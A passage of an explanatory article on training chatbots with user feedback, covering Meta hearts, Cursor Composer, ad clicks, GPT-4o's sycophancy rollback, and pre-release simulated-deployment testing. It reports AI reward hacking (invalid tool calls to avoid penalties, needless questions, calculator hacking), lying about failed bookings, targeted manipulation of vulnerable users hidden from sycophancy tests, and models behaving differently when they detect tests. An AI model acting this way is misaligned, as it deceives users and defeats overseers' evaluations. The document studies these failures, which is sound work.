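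Safety is part of the third target, and both versions trained on hearts broke the safety rules slightly more often. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't make this worse, so part of the rise may be chance. Still, it is generous to describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, as the study's summary does.

The conflict arises partly because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down, even if it was right to. The reward model therefore gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried removing such cases with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left the data unchanged and relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem. When Peng and colleagues corrected a few hundred complaints about proper refusals in WildChat, their reward model changed a great deal. Heart data offers less to correct, because users who complain state what they objected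 to, whereas a refusal without a heart looks like the 99.9% of other replies that also have none.

The best-known side effect is that the chatbot learned to say goodbye, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The third version could say goodbye repeatedly. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot wished them a good day and said goodbye each time.

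Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the second version. But it said "bye" nearly three times as often as the first version and asked about half as many follow-up questions, which looks like a milder case of the same fault. The tenant who wants a letter about a boiler may need a follow-up question, such as whether the landlord already knows.

Goodbyes and hearts both tend to come at the end of a conversation that went well, so they appear together in the logs even though a goodbye has little or no effect on whether the user sends a heart. A reward model trained only on logs can't separate correlation from causation here, and a billion more messages would contain the same pattern. Meta would have to try goodbyes at random moments to break the pattern, or else restrict the reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high.

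Apart from the goodbyes, the main change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed within 2% of the original. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues came to think it was probably useful only for tone and style. They don't report whether more people came back, although one of their main reasons for choosing hearts was the link with returning users.

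### Predicting hearts before a release

The same reward model predicted very well how users would react to a new chatbot. Han and colleagues used it to score the replies of ten earlier versions to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

A company can use such a score to stop a bad release before any user sees it. A developer without users would struggle to build one, since Meta used 100,000 heart reactions to train the reward model and past live tests to check it.

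None of those ten versions had been trained on hearts. Once a developer trains a chatbot to raise the score, over-optimization should weaken the link between the score and real hearts. The link held up reasonably well at the weights Meta tried. In the two heart-trained versions, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts from users rose by 9.7% and 28%. But a goodbye raises both numbers, so they can agree even when something has gone wrong. Han and colleagues recommend combining the score with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

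### A team that preferred paid judges

Another group at Meta had much the same user reactions available but chose not to use them as the main reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025, each with a seven-day A/B test.

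The team measured success in two ways. *Engagement breadth* is roughly how many days a week people use the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. *Engagement depth* is how much people use the characters, counting only those who use them. Seven of the eight versions improved on the model then in use, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gains came from new features, such as characters that send pictures.

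Most of the reward came from trained annotators. They read real users' conversations (after filters for privacy and safety) or chatted with the characters themselves, and chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict users' own behaviour, including hearts, thumbs and whether the person wrote again within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found these unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

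- People skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model learns to dislike questions.
- A thumbs-up often comes at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. OpenAI had run into a similar problem with ChatGPT.
- Romantic role-play and requests for pictures draw very different proportions of good and bad reactions, so a reward model can score a reply by recognising the topic.
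- A user's mood carries over from earlier turns, and the latest reply gets the credit or the blame.

Han and colleagues' chatbot, which said goodbye and left out questions, is an example of the effects the first two can have. In the end, the characters team predicted only whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the chat, and used these predictions only to help select replies for the model to imitate.

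Paid judges did not prevent reward hacking either. Training went too far with version 12. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 71% of the time on users' conversations, but only 44% of the time on conversations with internal testers. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The characters had also started using far more emojis. The team has since treated a win rate above 65%, which it can check before a release, as a warning sign.

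The most useful test for the question of private data compared newer prompts with older ones. Starting from the same model, the team ran reinforcement learning once with prompts from conversations with the latest version and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Each prompt included the conversation so far, so the newer prompts also contained the model's own recent replies. Training on the newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Few other experiments measure how much fresh private prompts help real users. Both sets were private, so the test didn't measure how well WildChat would have done, but public logs would probably have done worse because they are older still and contain replies from other companies' models.

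The annotators' judgements also became less useful over time. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to late September 2024 was right on 72.5% of test comparisons from that batch, but on only 57% of those collected by mid-October. Training on the new batch brought its accuracy back to 72%. A company that pays annotators for preferences therefore still benefits from a steady supply of new conversations for them to judge.

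These results all measure engagement, which is quite different from even the first target. A lonely person who chats for an extra hour counts as a success, whether or not the hour helped them. The characters did improve on a measure closer to following instructions. They broke their creators' instructions in 26.6% of test chats with the second version and in 5.8% with the eighth. But annotators had looked for such violations and rewritten the offending replies, so the improvement came more from the annotators' work than from users.

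### When to keep quiet

Programmers can run code and see whether it works, so their reactions to it should be a better guide to quality than heart reactions. Cursor first trained on programmers' reactions for Tab, the feature of its editor that suggests what to type next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that the company sees whether the programmer accepts each suggestion.

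Their simplified example of the reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Cursor trains its model to make a suggestion when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%, and to make none when the chance is below that. It releases an updated model, collects users' reactions for an hour and a half to two hours, trains on them and repeats the process.

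The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful and would be hard to learn from finished code.

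### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described doing the same with Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The system turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs it through a set of automatic tests. If the model hasn't got noticeably worse, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data is almost entirely on-policy.

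Their reason for using real people is that a developer can copy a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it's much harder to copy the programmer. Wu and Khatua had a similar experience with synthetic Reddit users. The drawback is that real users' reactions are noisy, so even with on-policy data, each update needs a very large batch to improve the model. A company with few users could not collect one in five hours.

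In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, duration or margin of error. Cursor has enough traffic that such small changes could easily be real, but nobody outside the company can check. The fall in latency also makes the other two figures harder to interpret, since people may complain less just because they wait less.

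Whether programmers keep a piece of code is a fairly demanding test, since they tend to remove what doesn't work. But it doesn't show that the code is correct, because a security hole that nobody notices also stays in.

### Escaping the penalty

Composer learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work. It acts on requests by calling tools, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, avoiding a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

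In the other hack, Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor hasn't published the formula, but an invented one shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the programmer keeps it and −1 if not, and a question earns 0. On a hard task where programmers keep 40% of edits, an edit earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question earns more. If the task is still hard after the programmer answers, asking another question still earns more than editing. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the engineers, who were monitoring it, changed the reward to stabilise it.

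Both hacks work like silence under Tab's reward. When an attempt is likely to be penalized, training favors any alternative that scores zero. Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent when it was uncertain, but users ask Composer to do tasks, and a question or a broken tool call leaves the task undone.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate it, so each hack becomes a bug report. The examples only partly support this. Needless questions may well have annoyed users, but the reward did not adequately count their annoyance, and the engineers found the problem by watching a chart. More users would not have helped until somebody changed the reward rule.

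Reward hacking doesn't require user reactions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an early version of GitHub Copilot's code-completion model, trained with rewards GitHub had designed, padded its suggestions with comments.

### How much of Composer comes from its users

Most of Composer's ability seems to come from sources other than users' reactions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next version, describes no training on live users' reactions. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on a large amount of code. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where the model tried each task several times and earned rewards for correct, concise code. Cursor also rewarded the model for its style and manner, and penalized habits such as leaving a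 to-do list unfinished.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 65.1 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |

A 25-point gain on CursorBench, the company's own test, can't be compared directly with a 2.28% increase in surviving edits. But the difference in size suggests that training on live reactions makes small improvements to a model whose skill comes from code and simulated tasks.

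Records of real use still shaped those tasks. Cursor matched the mix of training problems to what people most often ask for, and took the problems in CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters long, while those in the public tests run from about 1,200 to 3,000, because people at work don't spell everything out. A developer that knew only the public tests would prepare its model for longer, more detailed requests than people at work usually make.

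The next version moved further towards synthetic data. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to restore it so that the program's tests pass. The announcement doesn't mention users' reactions, but they may still have played some part, since DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the fine-tuning data as undisclosed. Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

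Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had finished buying it. The two companies had already begun training a much larger model on what Cursor called their "combined data". If that data includes programmers' reactions, a later model may show what those reactions add at a larger scale, but the announcement gives no results from live tests.

GitHub's new Copilot model offers a rough comparison, since the company reports a different kind of training. The model had a 12% higher acceptance rate than the old one, and 20% more of the characters it suggested stayed in people's code. GitHub describes training on nearly ten million code repositories, on synthetic examples, and on rewards for code that compiles, suits the file and saves effort. It used live tests to decide what to release, but doesn't report training on acceptances. The new model was also 35% quicker to respond, so the same doubt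 about latency applies. GitHub warns against relying on acceptance alone, which had favoured short, simple suggestions. At the least, a developer can raise acceptance and retention a good deal without using them as rewards.

### Clicks on advertisements

The largest of these studies that explains its statistics clearly is about advertising. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations of their text for them to choose from. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the model behind this tool, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, to write text that people click on.

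The training data came from advertisers who had tried several texts for the same advertisement while keeping the picture, title and intended audience the same. In each pair of these texts, the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) counted as the preferred one. Thousands of people may have seen each text, so one careless click had very little effect.

This supplies the comparison that a lone thumbs-up lacks. Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict click rates from single texts, and it was worse at ranking similar texts than the model trained on pairs. Han and colleagues lost only 3% by splitting up pairs, but the labels in their test already reflected a comparison. A raw click rate also depends on the picture and on who saw it, and only a pair cancels out those effects. Even pairs may not cancel them perfectly, because Meta's system decides who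 sees which text.

The A/B test ran for ten weeks from February 2024, with 34,849 US advertisers and about 640,000 ad variations. Each advertiser randomly got either the new model or the control. The click-through rate was about 3.1% with the control and 3.3% with the new model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from less than 1% to about 13%, and a difference this large would occur by chance alone about 3% of the time. So the new model very probably helped, but how much is uncertain even with this many advertisers.

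Advertisers also used more variations, an average of 19.9 each instead of 16.8, while creating about the same number of advertisements. They evidently liked the suggestions better. Some of the extra clicks may have come from the additional variations, since Meta's system can pick the best performers from a wider choice.

The tool's users were advertisers, while the clicks came from people who saw their ads. Advertisers want sales, but purchases were too rare to learn from, so Jiang and colleagues used clicks instead. A text that exaggerates might draw more clicks without increasing sales. The researchers also didn't check whether the new texts were as truthful as the old ones.

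### The missing control

The three main studies differ in what they rewarded, and in what the new model had to beat.

| | Han and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues, Composer | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction that users gave | A heart on a reply | Keeping or undoing edits, complaining | Clicking on an advertisement |
| Can they judge the quality? | Of the tone, yes; of the facts, often not | Often, by running the code | They know if it attracts them, not if it is honest |
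| Model in the control group | The same training without hearts | Not described in detail | Trained to imitate ads by another model and by contractors |
| Change in the live test | 9.7% and 28% more hearts | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer complaints | 6.7% higher click-through rate |

Clicks don't necessarily measure quality, even though they can be counted objectively. The Composer edits that users keep come closest, because programmers have a reason to remove edits that make a program crash. Hearts mostly reflect the user's mood. They have the largest percentage in the table, but they reveal the least about whether a reply was good, and they started from a rate of only one in a thousand.

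None of the three tests had a control group using a model trained on other data of equal cost. Han and colleagues came closest to a clean experiment, since the model versions they compared differed only in the weight given to hearts. Their experiment measures what hearts add to training that already includes paid judgements, but not whether something else would have added as much.

Jiang and colleagues trained their control model on other data, both synthetic and human-written, but only to imitate good examples. The new model started from that control model and then went through reinforcement learning, so some of the 6.7% may come from the extra training rather than from the clicks. Jiang and colleagues present the result mainly as evidence for reinforcement learning, but their study can't separate its effect from that of the clicks.

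The missing control need not have been expensive. Jiang and colleagues could have had a model pick the more attractive of two texts a million times, then run the same reinforcement learning on those choices. Lambert puts the price of a leading model's judgements at less than a cent each, so the choices would have cost under $10,000. Clicks might well have worked better for advertising, since nobody knows for certain what will attract people until they see it.

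Meta could have trained the chatbot on a language model's judgments of which of two replies was warmer. The versions trained on users' heart reactions changed mainly in tone, so a version trained this way might have earned nearly as many hearts without learning to say goodbye.

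## Training on user approval and the problem of sycophancy

Meta found the side effects of training on hearts in live tests, before it had chosen a version to release. OpenAI found a more serious one after release. In April 2025, it gave all ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o whose training included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic.

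### The April 2025 update

The release to ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

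OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". A longer account, published on May 2, described the training. OpenAI uses several rewards at once, based on whether a reply is correct, is safe, pleases users, and follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings were not entirely new to the training, since the April post describes them as one of the usual ways of teaching models to apply the Model Spec.

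The update also included changes involving memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

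OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. The incident is therefore good evidence that a company can release a flattering model while paying close attention to users' ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings made the model flattering.

Memory is another plausible cause. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A later Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), provided such evidence. It tested 14 models on messages that invited unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph user profile placed before them. Adding the profile, which required no training on anyone's ratings, made all 14 agree inappropriately more often, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model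 in the same family as the one in the incident. The users were invented, however, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

### Why the tests missed it

The new version did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

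An A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI's tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the product. If training on thumbs ratings teaches a model to flatter users, a test that counts those ratings will show the flattery as an improvement, and a larger sample will make that result look more certain.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its testers' impressions and let volunteers try some models early. The testers had come closest to catching the sycophancy, and a developer can employ people like them without having hundreds of millions of users.

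### Where the ranking flips

Suppose the tenant asks whether a weak legal claim against the landlord is strong. Reply A explains that the claim will probably fail. Reply B calls it excellent. The main reward, which stands for accuracy and the developer's principles, gives A 0.8 and B 0.5. The approval reward, which estimates the chance of a thumbs-up, gives A 0.3 and B 0.9. If approval has weight $w$, a reply's total reward is

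$$(1-w) \times \text{main reward} + w \times \text{approval}$$

| Weight on approval | Reply A, correct | Reply B, flattering | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | A |
| 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | B |

These numbers are invented, but they show how changes that look safe one at a time can fail together. Suppose a developer tests two new rewards, each with a weight of 0.2 and each favoring B as much as the approval reward does. With either one alone, A still scores higher. With both, the main reward's weight falls to 0.6 and B scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, though it hasn't published its weights, and a change to memory or data might not act like an extra reward.

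Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that ideal RLHF multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{\lambda r}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours high-reward replies. Suppose the model originally wrote B 20% of the time and A otherwise. With a weight of 0.5 on approval, B's reward is 0.15 higher than A's, so the model would write B 53% of the time at $\lambda = 10$ and 83% at $\lambda = 20$. With a weight of 0.2, it would write B only 7% of the time at $\lambda = 10$.

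Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes a model more sycophantic if replies that endorse a user's false belief earn more reward on average than replies that correct it. Under stronger training, a few flattering replies with very high scores may be enough to have this effect, even if corrections earn more on average. The effect almost vanishes when the model is already sure of the answer and hardly ever writes the flattering reply. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement for some prompts, and the direction of this bias predicted how the language model's behaviour changed.

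### Do people in general prefer agreement?

This mechanism doesn't require the ratings to be private, or even to come from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same bias in three public datasets of human choices.

Counting agreement alone would be misleading, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. The study therefore used a language model to label each claim a user made as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and then to rate the reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement). Endorsing a false claim counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid one counts as inappropriate pushback. The model's verdict matched that of the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples. The study then measured how often people preferred the more agreeable reply.

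| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, choosing from four replies | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Overall, crowdworkers leaned towards agreement as much as members of the public asking their own questions.

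The gap varied widely with the kind of claim. For valid factual claims, where agreement is right, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 4 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, such as a mistaken belief about who started a family quarrel, it was 23 points in Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. The Arena gap rose from 8 points for low-stakes claims to 16 for high-stakes ones, while the HH-RLHF gap fell from 12.5 to 3. Training on the preferences of Arena's visitors may therefore be riskier than training on those of crowdworkers in the cases that matter most, even though the average gaps are similar.

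Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. This is a fair description of the datasets, but the study did not involve training models on the human choices, and Shapira and colleagues argue that even a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general. The three datasets differ in their topics and replies as well as in who did the choosing, so the low figure for Community Alignment can't be attributed to its annotators alone.

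Checking that annotators agree with one another would not remove a bias they share, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove it either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for rewarding various good qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 qualities likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small Llama model on each. These models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% when the rubrics rewarded the opposite quality. The effect was small even though the qualities were chosen to produce one, and 20 qualities picked at random gave no consistent result.

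### Ratings from a private store

The closest look at private ratings is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used a model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The study looked for conversations that might leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed a moral judgement or personal decision to Claude. Claude confirmed some users' theories that they were being persecuted, and for others it wrote every message to a romantic interest and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next.

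Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had apparently come to believe something false because of Claude also gave higher ratings than average. But users who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements gave ratings well below average, and often said they regretted what they had done.

The ratings don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Perhaps people who bring a personal crisis to a chatbot are grateful for almost any help, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

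Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Picking the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change how often they were disempowering. The preference model was therefore less biased towards disempowering replies than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did little to reduce them. The comparison with real users' ratings is rough because the prompts were artificial.

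On this evidence, sycophancy comes from asking people whether they like a reply, and it appears with both private and public ratings. Private ratings may make it worse because users rate replies to their own questions and may, for instance, hope to hear that their legal claim is strong.

### Learning whom to flatter

Users also face a risk that annotators mostly avoid, because they reveal a lot about themselves in conversation and a model could learn to tailor its tricks to each of them. A model has no information about the annotator who will read its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

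In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on good and bad ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users looking for an excuse to take drugs or commit violence rewarded the model for encouraging them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds.

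The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to sway. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions in its prompt, encouraged them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same as the original model on common tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Averaging over all users would also have hidden the problem.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead began talking people out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

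Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings to 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were easy to sway. When the prompt presented the chatbot as a therapist and described the user as vulnerable, larger models exploited such users less. When the chatbot was a general assistant and had to infer from a user's style that they wanted approval, larger models exploited them more, as they did with political opinions. Larger models apparently respond more to explicit warnings and are better at detecting which users want agreement.

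Safety training protected against harmful behavior in the therapy setting. Two models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, despite being much larger. But it was hard to predict how well a model would resist becoming harmful. One model with four billion parameters treated vulnerable users and others alike at first, but later exploited the vulnerable ones more than the two smallest models in its family did.

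All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024, so we don't know whether today's leading models would learn the same thing. Both studies also used simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users are much more sycophantic than real people and become more so as a conversation goes on, so simulated users may be easier to win over. More recent models can avoid plain flattery. When given no user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time, with several Claude models close to zero. But this kind of test might miss a model that flatters only a few people, as sycophancy tests did in the study by Williams and colleagues.

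### Giving truth its own reward

The obvious remedy, a low weight on approval with separate rewards for truth and safety, may not be enough. Meta did this with hearts, and safety violations still rose slightly. The worked example suggests that a low weight can fail because the ranking flips at a different weight for every prompt. If the tenant were desperate for good news, and the approval scores were only 0.1 for A and 1.0 for B, B would rank higher at any weight above 0.25.

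Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with equal weights, the penalty would lower B's score by 0.15, and the model would keep writing B 20% of the time. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false, and users' ratings don't show this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether users' claims in preference data are valid and giving less weight to pairs that reward the wrong kind of agreement. This also requires knowing which claims are false, though a good language model can now do much of the checking.

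A model may keep a fault even after its reward is corrected if the training prompts contain the same fault. Nie and colleagues at Meta, who had rejected thumbs ratings as a direct reward for their characters, tried to stop the characters from using too many emojis by hiding all emojis from the reward model. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery could persist in the same way if a company takes its training prompts from conversations with a flattering chatbot.

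### Asking again later

After the incident, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it didn't report how well this worked in either of its two accounts. Collecting ratings later should help when users find out that the advice was bad, as the low ratings from Claude users with regrets suggest. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed went on believing them, so their later ratings would probably be just as favourable.

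In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had raters judge a conversation only after seeing its outcome, so a chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes. In their main experiments, the chatbot advised customers who couldn't see product details. During training, a language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, learned whether the product met its needs, and then rated the advice. When trained on immediate ratings instead, the chatbot claimed that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't, whereas training on ratings given after the outcome led it to admit that none of the televisions did.

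Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. The participants knew what they had to look for, and they rated the chatbot before and after learning what they had bought.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
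| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that measured only the first row would have shown no difference between an honest adviser and a misleading one. The honest version also did better on public truthfulness tests, though it was trained only on shopping.

Shopping is an easy case because the product either has the feature or doesn't, and the buyer soon finds out. The tenant's claim might take a year to reach a court, and might fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Developers without users can simulate outcomes, as Liang and colleagues did, but only a company with users can ask the tenant months later what the judge decided. That answer could be more useful than many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, though such answers would still come mostly from people who choose to reply.

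Training on immediate approval helps with the first target, pleasing users, but even that benefit may not last. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, approval fell by more than a point once people knew what they had bought. Such training can also help a model follow instructions when users can see the fault, such as a letter that is too long. It does the most damage to accuracy and to adherence to the developer's principles. GPT-4o was sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against it.

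## Using private conversations to find a model's failures

Stored conversations can help a company catch faults like GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, even if it doesn't train on those conversations. The company has an unreleased model answer real requests from past users and counts how often the answers go wrong.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI published a first version of this method in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Suppose an older model wrote a letter for the tenant, who complained about its length and then asked how long the law gives a landlord to make repairs. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to that last question, deletes the old answer and has the new model write another. A grader (GPT-5 Thinking) checks the new answer for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour,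 such as inventing the results of a search. If 20 of 100,000 answers show one of these behaviours, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. Once the model is public, OpenAI grades a sample of its real answers in the same way and compares the rates.

These rates measure the third target, which is whether the model behaves as the developer's principles require. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

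Invented tests cover only the faults that their writers thought of. A random sample of real requests has roughly the mix of topics that the new model will face, so it can reveal unexpected faults. For example, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something, a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the replayed conversations would have caught this before release. But they ran the search in hindsight, and calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misbehaviour in the study, so it was fairly easy to find.

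Real requests also make it harder for a model to notice a test and behave better because of it. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations. Many of the conventional tests were recognizable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% with real users.

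### How good the forecasts were

Meta's heart score predicted how users would react to a chatbot, whereas OpenAI's method predicts what the chatbot will do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The table shows three of the better and three of the worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

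| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
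| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

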